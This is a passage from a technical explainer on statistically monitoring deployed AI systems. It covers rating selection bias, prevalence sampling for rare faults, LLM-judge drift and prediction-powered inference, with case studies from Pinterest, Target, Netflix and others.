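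Now suppose satisfied users become half as likely to rate, perhaps because a redesign made the buttons less prominent. The team still gets 10 negative ratings but only nine positive ones, so the rejection rate among rated outputs rises to 10/19, or 53%, although quality hasn't changed.

The general rule is easier to see in odds, the number of negative cases for each positive one:

odds among ratings = true odds × (rating rate of dissatisfied users / rating rate of satisfied users)

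The true odds of a user being dissatisfied are 1 to 9. Dissatisfied users were at first five times as likely to rate, so the odds among raters were 5 to 9, or 36% dissatisfied. When they become ten times as likely, the odds are 10 to 9, or 53%. Collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the share among raters, not among all users. With enough ratings, the jump would exceed any control limit, and the team would look for a fault in the assistant.

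Counting ratings per output shown can help the team avoid this mistake. If quality had fallen enough to produce the 53% while rating habits stayed the same, there would be about 18 negative and 16 positive ratings per 1,000 outputs. If negative ratings stay at 10 while positive ratings drop from 18 to 9, that suggests satisfied users are rating less often. It doesn't prove it, because the same counts would appear if 55% of users were dissatisfied and only 1.8% of them rated, while satisfied users still rated 2% of the time.

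Some evidence suggests that people's willingness to rate can change with the product. When Atlassian gave its reviewer more context about each code change, the share of reviews that received any rating rose from 4% to 8.8%. The trial had only 34 reviews in the group with context, so 8.8% would be three reviews, and the rise may be due to chance.

Google's blind rating could not have detected this kind of bias, because the sample included only comments that users had already rated. It tested whether those users had judged fairly, but not whether the comments they chose to rate were typical. To test that, the raters would also have needed a random sample of the comments that users had ignored.

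### A Bayesian correction

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to estimate true quality from the ratings alone. Their method groups conversations by topic, counts the conversations, ratings and positive ratings in each, and estimates each topic's share of good answers. For topics with few ratings, the estimate also draws on ratings from other topics, so three negative ratings can't bring it down to zero. The method then weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

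The weighting corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often within a topic. Each topic has three unknowns (the share of good answers and the two rating rates) and only two useful observations (how many people rated and how many of those ratings were positive). To estimate the unknowns, the researchers add loose assumptions, called priors, about how people use rating buttons. These are centred on satisfied users rating 7% of the time and dissatisfied users being 2.5 times as likely to rate. The researchers make no such assumption about the share of good answers.

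They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They counted answers scoring 7 or more as good, which was 62.5% of them. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. Dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The table shows how close each estimate came.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | Error in percentage points |
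|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ratings | 26% | 36 |
| Topic weighting without the priors | 36% | 26 |
| Topic weighting with the priors | 55% | 8 |

The method also gives a 95% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. In 50 repetitions with new simulated users, the interval contained the true value every time with the priors and never without them. In further tests with a bias limit ranging from none to 30:1, the error with the priors was between 4 and 13 points. When there was no difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points for the plain average to 12.5.

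The test conditions were favourable. The simulated satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of the time depending on the topic, and their average of 7% was exactly the centre of the prior. They also always clicked the button that matched the hidden score. Users rated 16.7% of the answers, far more than the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers give as typical of real systems. The researchers left out about 49% of the answers because they didn't fit into any topic.

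Even under these conditions, the intervals were typically 40 points wide, which is narrow enough to show that a plain average of 26% is badly wrong but too wide to detect a rise in the rejection rate from 8% to 10%. The correction also depends on stable rating habits. In the example with 1,000 users, a team that assumed dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate would correctly turn the 36% into 10%. If it kept that assumption after satisfied users began rating half as often, it would turn the 53% into 18%, and quality would still seem to have fallen sharply. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend setting the priors once and keeping them for as long as the feedback buttons stay the same, but users' rating habits may change during that time.

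They also propose three triggers for detecting drift:

- If the mix of topics differs enough from the previous period, the system groups the conversations again. The default limit is 0.05 on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.
- If the ratings on a topic fit two separate quality levels for the two periods more than ten times better than a single level, the system raises an alert for that topic.
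- If the share of conversations that fit no topic keeps rising, the system looks for new topics.

The researchers have not tested any of these triggers. They leave measuring the rates of correct detections and false alarms on real traffic to future work, and the UltraFeedback experiment tests only the estimate of quality at a fixed time. The alert for individual topics could also go off when rating habits change but quality does not, since the ratings can look the same in both cases.

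Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the correction against a small set of conversations that people have judged. If the team draws that set at random from all conversations, it also provides a separate estimate of the fault rate. If the true rate is 10%, an estimate from 200 judged conversations would usually fall within about four percentage points of it, a much narrower range than the correction's. Rare faults need far larger samples or a different sampling method.

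## Finding rare faults: prevalence sampling on a content platform

A random sample of 1,000 outputs will usually miss a rare fault. If an assistant makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 outputs, the sample has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, a team has to review about 30,000 outputs.

Rare faults can still affect many people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that 0.076% of conversations with a language model have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

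Measuring how often a fault occurs takes many more cases than noticing it. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Liu (2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the error within 20% requires roughly 100 violations in the sample. The number of rare faults in a random sample typically varies by about its square root, so a sample that should contain 100 will nearly always contain between 80 and 120. If one output in 10,000 has a fault, the team would have to review a million outputs to find about 100 faults. That would take about 167,000 hours at ten minutes per output, which is Uber's estimate for reviewing one commit.

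### What a clean sample rules out

If a review finds no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit for the true rate. Let *p* be the true rate and *n* the number of outputs in the random sample. The probability that none of them is faulty is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. If a sample of 300 outputs contains no faults, the true rate could still be about 1%.

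*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends this rule to surgeons. Several published series of keyhole operations reported no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or, in a smaller series, 12 in 100.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations, looking for any in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm and Ash failed to offer crisis resources, such as a hotline. They found none, so the failure rate is probably no more than 3/600, or 0.5% of all conversations.

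However, only six of the 600 conversations contained such a disclosure, so Ash had six chances to fail. The approximation is poor for a sample this small, but the exact equation with *n* = 6 gives a limit of 39%. If Ash failed 39% of the users who need crisis resources, it would still have a 5% chance of passing this test.

### Drawing suspicious outputs more often

A team can find more faults with the same amount of work if it has a risk score, a rough prediction of which outputs are faulty. Suppose an assistant produces a million outputs in a week and 100 of them are faulty. A classifier marks 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 80 of the faulty ones. The team has time to review 2,000 outputs. A plain random sample of that size would contain 0.2 faults on average, so the team would find nothing in about four weeks out of five. Instead, the team draws 1,000 outputs at random from those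 the classifier marked and 1,000 from the rest.

| | Suspicious outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the week | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Actual faults | 80 | 20 |
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outputs that each reviewed one stands for | 10 | 990 |
| Average number of faults found | 8 | 0.02 |

In a typical week the team finds eight faults, all of them suspicious outputs. Eight out of 2,000 is 0.4%, or 40 times the true rate of 0.01%, because the team deliberately picked outputs that were likely to be faulty. To remove this bias, it weights each reviewed output by the inverse of its selection probability. A suspicious output had a one in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 outputs. Any other output had a one in 990 chance and stands for 990. The estimated rate is

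(8 × 10 + 0 × 990) / 1,000,000 = 0.008%

This is close to the true rate. A plain random sample would need 80,000 outputs to find as many faults. The weighting works because an output with selection probability *q* counts as 1/q when the team draws it and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts as q × 1/q = 1, whatever its risk score. The estimate here is slightly low because the team found none of the 20 faults among the other outputs.

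The correction can change the estimate a lot. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do. Skills with scripts made up 11.5% of the collection, but the researchers made them 40% of the sample to study them in detail. Of the sampled skills, 38.7% had a flaw. Weighting reduced the figure to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated scan found in the full collection.

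An AI system's stated confidence can serve as the risk score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by confidence, draws a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size. This can make the estimate more precise even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. For example, a model may be right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, as long as it is right even less often when it reports lower confidence. A team can also use early failures to decide where to look for more. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for language models that fail too rarely for ordinary tests, relying on the finding that their failures cluster in certain kinds of input.

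### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The method can be applied to AI outputs, but the figures can't, because they measure content that users post.

Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a particular policy, so each violating post counts in proportion to its views. User reports are a poor substitute because many people don't report harmful content, including some who were looking for it. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

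Each day the system draws posts with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk scores come from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The constant gives even posts with scores near zero some chance of being selected, and a post without a score typically gets the day's median score. An AI reply usually has only one reader, so an AI team could leave out view counts and sample by risk alone.

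A language model labels each sampled post and gives a short reason. Its prompt, which includes the policy, takes about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), plus about 400 for each image. Before Pinterest starts using a measurement, it compares the model's labels with those of its policy experts and with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people keep checking a random part of each day's sample. On test sets labelled by experts, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of human reviewers.

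The table gives typical figures for three policy areas, which Pinterest doesn't name. The last column is the smallest relative change between two weeks that the system has an 80% chance of detecting. For example, a rise from 1.00% to 1.05% is a 5% change. When the weekly average changes by more than the amount in the last column, the system alerts an employee on call.

| Policy area | Posts labelled per day | Violations found, relative to sampling by views alone | Smallest detectable change |
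|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times as many | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times as many | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times as many | 5.0% |

Finding more violations improves precision, but less than proportionally. At best, the width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number found, so 11.4 times as many violations make the interval at most 70% narrower. At YouTube, a similar method more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the interval by over 30%. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 posts, of which about 0.5% were violations. In samples of 10,000, using the risk score raised the share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%.

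Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, but we can estimate a rough lower limit from the table. For area B, detecting a 6.5% change between two weeks requires at least 530 violations in each day's sample, by the usual formula. Sampling by views alone would find 11.4 times fewer, or about 46 in 100,000, so the prevalence is probably at least 0.05%. The same calculation gives at least 0.2% for area A and 0.8% for area C. Even the lowest of these rates is several times higher than one in 10,000, so the table doesn't show how well the method works for faults as rare as one in 10,000.

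Labels from the language model cost about 95% less than human ones, and they arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. This let Pinterest replace monthly or quarterly studies with daily ones. Labeling 100,000 posts a day at about 3,500 tokens each still takes 350 million tokens, although Pinterest lowers the cost by reusing the repeated part of the prompt.

Using a language model to label outputs also makes much larger plain samples practical. To estimate how often its models misbehave in real use, OpenAI had a language model grade roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in a sample of 200,000.

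When violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can produce a misleading estimate of prevalence. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts and the true prevalence is also 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false, and measured prevalence is nearly double the true figure unless the team corrects it with human labels. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. Dobi and colleagues also report that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does. More labels wouldn't reduce the variation from those two sources.

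### Faults with low risk scores

In the example with a million outputs, 20 of the 100 faults were not among the suspicious outputs. The team will find one of these 20 in about one week in 50. Because that one fault represents 990 outputs, the week's estimate jumps from around 80 faults to around 1,070, more than ten times the true number. Over many weeks the estimates average 100, but only because one very high estimate offsets 49 that are usually a little low.

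The confidence interval is also misleading in the quiet weeks. Eight faults found among the suspicious outputs give an estimate of 80, with an interval of roughly 25 to 135 by the usual formula, but that interval reflects only the uncertainty about that group. By the rule of three, finding no faults in 1,000 outputs from the other group rules out only fault rates above 0.3%, so its 990,000 outputs could still contain up to 2,970 faults. Liu found the same problem in a simulation with samples of 1,000. When the sample happened to include no violations from the low-risk group, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small.

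The problem gets worse if the team concentrates too heavily on high scores. Pinterest's formula can raise the risk score to a power. Pinterest uses a power of 1, so a post with a score of 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular post with a score of 0.1. With a power of 4, it would be about 6,600 times as likely. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, 20% of the posts sampled with a power of 4 were violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a power of 1. A few posts with very large weights dominated each estimate, so 10,000 labels gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend the lowest power that finds enough violations.

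Liu's solution is to reserve a fixed share of the sample for plain random draws. With a share of 20%, no output can have more than five times the weight it would have in a plain random sample. In the example, each output in a plain sample of 2,000 would stand for 500 outputs, so the maximum would be 2,500. This limits how much a single unexpected fault can distort the estimate, but finding out how many faults the low-risk outputs contain still requires a larger sample of them.

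Unfinished reviews can also bias the estimate. Suppose the reviewers start with the suspicious outputs and have completed 1,500 of the 2,000 reviews when the team calculates the rate. If the team scales its result up by a third to allow for the missing reviews, the estimate rises from 80 faults to 107, even though the reviewers have already checked all the suspicious outputs. The team can avoid this by calculating each group's rate separately, using only that group's completed reviews.

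If the risk score becomes less accurate, the prevalence estimate becomes less precise but not biased. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the simulated scores, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval became 63% wider. When Pinterest updates a scoring model, it calculates prevalence with both the old and the new scores and checks that the results agree.

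Faults can also shift to content with low risk scores. Liu warns that people who upload forbidden videos may adapt to the classifier. Something similar could happen if developers train an AI system to avoid outputs that the risk model flags, because the remaining faults would increasingly be ones the risk model misses. Pinterest may already have this problem to some extent. If its enforcement models remove the violations they detect, many of those still on the site will have low scores.

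### Faults nobody has defined

Pinterest's language model checks only whether a post violates a written policy. If a harmful post doesn't violate any policy, the system counts it as acceptable, and a larger sample won't change that. The same problem can occur when monitoring AI outputs. For example, a grader that used Google's old advice on Python imports would have approved AutoCommenter's outdated comments.

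The figure also depends on the definition and the unit of counting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly. A lower estimate a year later could therefore reflect a new definition, even if just as many users were in distress. Pinterest periodically relabels old samples under its current policies so that it can compare periods.

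To discover a new kind of fault, people or models have to examine outputs without a fixed list of what to look for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. OpenAI then estimates how often the new replies contain known kinds of misbehaviour and searches them for new kinds. If it finds one, the team can define it and go back over the same replies to estimate how common it is.

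Pinterest does a more limited version of this search. Its experts study widely viewed violations that recur in the samples over several days, and sometimes identify a new kind of threat. But they study only posts that the language model has already labelled as violations, so they would still miss a type of harm that no policy covers.

### Reviewing only what a detector flags

Many teams review only the outputs a detector flags. This finds faults efficiently but doesn't give an overall rate. Besides the random sample of 600 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues had an LLM judge screen 20,000 conversations with Ash, and it flagged 800. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

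The three failures are 3.75% of the 80 confirmed cases, 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, and 0.015% of all 20,000. The 0.015% is only a minimum for Ash's overall failure rate, because clinicians read hardly any of the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag.

Weighting alone can't solve this problem, because unflagged conversations have no chance of selection and the flagged ones can't be weighted to represent them. The team also has to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, as the clinicians did when they read the 600. Pinterest's small constant serves the same purpose by giving every post some chance of selection.

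Checking conversations just below the detector's threshold also helps, because missed cases are most likely there. The judge examined each conversation four times. In September 2025, a single flag was enough to send a conversation for review, unless the safety classifier had already caught it. The judge flagged 318 conversations only once or twice, and the review process found no failures among them. The clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms, so in December a conversation needed at least three flags to be reviewed. The September result makes the stricter threshold seem reasonable, but by the rule of three, up to 0.94% of conversations with one or two flags could still be failures.

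A team that needs both an overall rate and plenty of examples can keep two samples. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use what people told them in earlier conversations, bases all its rates on a sample of 1,227 user messages drawn without regard to whether they required memory. Only 40 of them required it, too few to compare systems. The researchers searched the remaining messages and added 364 that required memory, but they did not use these to estimate how common such messages are.

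Difficult cases can be just as misleading when a team wants to predict a rate. In OpenAI's tests across four model releases, ordinary recent conversations were a better predictor of how often a new model would misbehave after release than conversations chosen because they were likely to provoke misbehaviour.

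## When a language model does the reviewing

LLM judges can check far more outputs than people can. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* that during a recent trial, Netflix generated hundreds of thousands of short explanations a week for why it recommends a title, and had language models judge every one. The retailer Target uses an LLM judge partly because it is faster than waiting days for clicks and purchases to reveal a bad recommendation, according to Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) in *MOSS*.

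Target's judge, OpenAI's o3 model, agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 85% of 498 recommendations, and o3 matched each of them on about 84%. A judge that approved everything would have scored almost as well, because 83% of the recommendations were acceptable. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 between the two reviewers and 0.52 between o3 and each reviewer.

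### A score with two possible causes

If the share of outputs that a judge marks as bad rises from 6% to 8%, either the outputs got worse or the judge got stricter. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. A team may not know its judge has changed, because some model names are aliases that the provider can point to a new version. To detect such changes, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had each of its 12 judges score the same 12 essays at intervals during the study. The check revealed that a provider had withdrawn one of the judges.

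Newer judges are not reliably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model's average barely changed, but it was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each.

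The update also changed 59% of the proposals in Mistral's top 30%. Most of that turnover was noise, since it was only about 14 percentage points higher than the turnover from running the same version twice.

Each kind of change needs a different remedy. If all scores shift by a similar amount, the team can convert old scores to the new scale. If the judge now ranks outputs differently, no conversion will work, and the team has to rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to the judge, on items of known quality, are enough to tell which change has occurred. They set the cutoffs for this diagnosis after seeing much of their data, but the same cutoffs also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models.

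### Rescoring the same items

A team can also run such a check continuously. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of "anchors", outputs that people have already labelled, and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The anchors stay the same even if the product gets worse, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which the judge changed after the first 300. In one test, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the old one and gave scores that were higher by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection took about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

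A stricter judge is harder to handle because it also makes the product look worse. Li's rule gives the verdict "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within a set number of outputs after it. With a stricter judge prompt and a margin of 300 outputs, the rule gave that verdict in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and wrongly gave "product" alone in the other ten. But the product had also got worse in half of the 120 runs, and Li counted "judge" as correct there too, so after that verdict the team still has to check whether the product has got worse.

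Li also tried a common alternative that tests the gap between judge and human scores on a rolling window after every new observation. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant replies where nothing had changed, another case of the repeated-testing problem.

### MOSS: a history of judge scores

MOSS (Model Sanity Service) has monitored Target's recommendations for more than six months. Target also applies it to search results and special offers. Every four hours it samples products, favouring those with more traffic, and o3 scores each recommended item from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or less counts as an alert, and a second prompt sorts the alerts by likely cause, such as the wrong product category.

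After each run, MOSS adds a record to a history file for every type of recommendation. The record holds the time, the judge's name, the mean and median scores, the alert rate and the number of pairs scored. MOSS then makes two comparisons and notifies the team if the mean score is lower or the alert rate is higher.

| Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|
| Latest run against the past 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Score down 2.5, or alert rate up 25 |
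| Past 7 days against the past 30 days | Score down 1.0, or alert rate up 10 | Score down 2.0, or alert rate up 20 |

MOSS also flags a sudden two-point rise in the mean score, because a data fault is a more likely explanation than such a large improvement. It sends no drift alerts until the history goes back three days, to avoid noise from a new judge or a new type of recommendation.

The second comparison, between the 7-day and 30-day averages, is meant to catch slow decline, but it can miss a large one. Suppose the alert rate rises by 0.8 percentage points a day and the mean score falls by 0.05 a day. The 7-day average reflects conditions about 3.5 days ago, and the 30-day average about 15 days ago. The gap between them therefore settles at 11.5 days of change, or 9.2 percentage points in the alert rate and 0.6 points in the score. Neither is enough to trigger a warning, yet over a month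 the alert rate would rise by 24 points, for example from 28% to 52%. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would catch this. Nesen and colleagues describe the limits as the operators' initial choices and have not yet measured detection delays or false alarms.

Changing the judge's instructions can change the alert rate even when the outputs are nearly the same. Target rewrote the prompt for its judge, o3, to make the replies easier for software to read and to reduce the number of alerts. On nearly the same set of recommendations, the share that triggered an alert fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. On a dashboard, the recommendations would have seemed to improve.

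The new prompt also made o3 less accurate overall. The table shows each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad recommendation below a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Judge | Original prompt | Prompt rewritten for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |

With the rewritten prompt, GPT-5 did little better than guessing. o3's alerts became more accurate for related items, which make up most of the traffic, but for substitute products it caught only 32% of the bad recommendations (6 of 19), down from 63% (12 of 19). The sample is small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Target kept the new prompt because it produced a manageable number of alerts.

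The stored history can't show whether the product or the judge has changed. It includes the judge's name, but the provider can replace the model behind that name. Nesen and colleagues therefore intend the history to be used alongside regular rescoring of a fixed set, much like Li's anchors.

MOSS has nevertheless found two real defects. One affected a small group of rarely viewed products, so its effect would have been diluted in overall click rates. The other was in the software that filled empty places in product bundles, which had paired a children's board book with an adult horror novel. On the same 99 products, the alert rate was 41.6% with the old software and 9.8% with its replacement. Both tests used the same judge and prompt, so a change in either can't explain the difference.

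### Netflix's weekly relabelling

Netflix uses three judges to measure the quality of explanations, one for each condition that an explanation must meet. It keeps the conditions confidential. If a judge rejects an explanation, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and gets up to three more attempts before Netflix drops the explanation.

Every week, people label a sample of about 300 explanations. It includes some that passed at once, some that passed after revision and some that Netflix dropped, so the labellers can find both bad explanations the judges passed and good ones the judges rejected. The sample favours newer titles, where the judges are most likely to make mistakes. Each group's share of the sample stays fixed, so results can be compared from week to week. But Netflix would have to weight the groups before estimating a failure rate for all explanations.

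At least three people label each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then scores the judge and each person against that verdict on three measures: the share of bad explanations they reject, the share of good ones they pass, and how often they reject a bad explanation for the right reason. On every measure, the judge has to satisfy this rule:

judge's score ≥ average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

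Suppose three people reject 90%, 86% and 82% of the bad explanations. Their average is 86% and the standard deviation is four points, so the judge has to reject at least 78%. The next week, they might reject 88%, 76% and 64%. The average is then 76%, the standard deviation is 12 points, and the limit falls to 52%. A judge that rejected 70% would fail in the first week and pass in the second. This is reasonable if the second week's cases were harder, but the limit would fall just as far if one of the raters had become careless. The limit also depends on a standard deviation that may come from only three numbers, which is a very rough estimate. Netflix could reduce both problems by including some explanations with settled verdicts every week and checking the raters against those.

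If the judge falls below the limit on any measure, either in the whole sample or among new titles, Netflix starts retuning it. Another language model reads the cases where the judge gave the wrong verdict, or the right verdict for the wrong reason, and rewrites the judge's instructions. People must approve the new instructions before Netflix uses them, and Netflix keeps the old ones in case it needs to restore them. The judge stayed above the limit throughout a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, so this procedure has never run in live use.

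The weekly review was still useful because people noticed faults that the agreement scores didn't reflect. Some explanations met every condition but were confusing. Others compared stand-up comedy specials that shared descriptive tags but came from very different cultural contexts. A judge and a rater following the same incomplete guidelines will agree that such an explanation is acceptable. When a fault recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines, which changes the standard for both the judge and the rater.

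A lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass could come from a fault in the writing model or from a stricter judge. Kong and colleagues also suggest that it would point to the writing model, but that isn't safe to assume without checking the people's labels, which show whether the judge has started to reject good drafts.

### Correcting many judge labels with a few human ones

Human labels can also correct the judge's estimate of how many outputs are bad. This method is called prediction-powered inference. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) introduces GLIDE, a free software library for it.

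Suppose a judge marks 6% of 10,000 outputs as bad. People also label a random 500 of them and find that 8% are bad, while the judge marked only 5% of those same 500. The judge's rate was three percentage points too low on this sample, so the team adds three points to its overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

= 6% + (8% − 5%) = 9%

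The estimate is higher than the human reviewers' 8% because the sample seems to contain slightly fewer bad outputs than the rest. The judge marked 5% of the sample but 6% of the total.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the part in brackets, which rests on only 500 outputs, and it depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. They marked 25 and 40 outputs as bad. If 20 of these were the same, they disagreed on 25 outputs: 20 that only the people marked and five that only the judge marked. The standard error of the correction is then

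√((0.05 − 0.03²) / 500) = 0.99 percentage points

where 0.05 is the share of outputs they disagreed on and 0.03 is the average difference. The judge's rate on 10,000 outputs has a standard error of only 0.24 points, so it adds very little. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 11%. The people's labels alone would give 8% with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels are worth roughly 220 extra human ones. That is a real saving, but it doesn't come close to replacing the people.

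A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If only ten of the outputs they marked were the same, they would disagree on 45 outputs, and the standard error of the correction would rise to 1.3 points, more than for the human labels alone. The version in GLIDE's *Monitors* therefore gives the judge a weight:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

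A weight of one gives essentially the first formula, and a weight of zero ignores the judge. With a weight of one half, the estimate in the example would be about 8.5%. The software calculates the weight from how closely the judge's labels follow the human reviewers' labels.

The method assumes that GLIDE's users draw the human-labelled outputs at random. Suppose the team had people check only outputs that the judge marked as bad, and those people agreed that 80% were bad. The correction would be 80% − 100%, or minus 20 points, and the corrected rate would be minus 14%, which is impossible. A less skewed sample would give a rate that is plausible but still wrong.

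With fresh human labels, the correction also accounts for a change in the judge. If the judge became stricter and marked 9% of all outputs and 8% of the sample, while people still marked 8% of the sample, the corrected rate would be 9% + (8% − 8%) = 9%. This is the same corrected rate as before, even though the judge's own rate would have risen by half.

### Alarms on a corrected rate

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* applies this correction to simulated conversations with a customer-service assistant. The judge labels 100 conversations a week for 50 weeks, and people review 20 of each 100. The team wants an alarm if more than 30% of conversations contain made-up information.

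The tutorial compares two methods. One calculates a new confidence interval every week and raises an alarm whenever the whole interval is above 30%. The other, the monitor, averages the corrected rates of all weeks so far and calculates a lower limit that allows for repeated checks, as confidence sequences do in A/B tests. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds 30%.

| True rate in the simulation | Separate check each week | Monitor |
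|---|---|---|
| Stays at 28% | False alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50 | No alarm |
| Rises from 28% to 63% after week 15 | First alarm in week 10, before the rise | Alarm in week 38 |

The monitor avoided the false alarms, but it was very slow. In the second simulation, the true rate passed 30% in week 18 and was about 55% by week 38. The delay comes largely from averaging over the whole history, because later weeks have to outweigh 15 good ones before the average moves far enough. *Monitors* acknowledges this weakness and recommends averaging over only the recent weeks when a team wants a quicker response. A CUSUM doesn't have this weakness, but it lacks the monitor's lifetime limit on false alarms.

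The table reports one simulated run of each kind. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* repeats the comparison on 250 streams with other settings. The separate checks again exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate, while the monitor stayed well below it. The monitor also detected real changes sooner with the judge's labels than with human labels alone.

The tutorial is based on research by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their monitor estimates a baseline error rate from a period of normal operation, so it doesn't need a fixed limit like 30%. It raises an alarm when the lower limit for the running average exceeds the upper limit for the baseline plus a tolerance. They prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the team chooses, however bad the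 judge is.

In one experiment, a small language model answered exam-style questions while a larger model acted as judge. At each step, the monitor received one answer with a correct label and 15 with labels from the judge. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Using only the correct labels, the monitor raised its alarm at step 530, a delay of 250 steps. Adding the judge's labels brought the alarm forward to about step 500, a delay of 220 steps. The choice of judge had a larger effect, with average alarms ranging from step 509 for the weakest judge to step 450 for the strongest. Even the strongest judge left a delay of 170 steps, so a judge's labels don't remove most of the delay that comes with a strict guarantee against false alarms.

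### Measures that don't need a correct answer

Monitoring would be even easier without human labels, using only properties that software can measure on any output, such as whether an answer contradicts itself. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such measures fall when a model starts making mistakes in long conversations.

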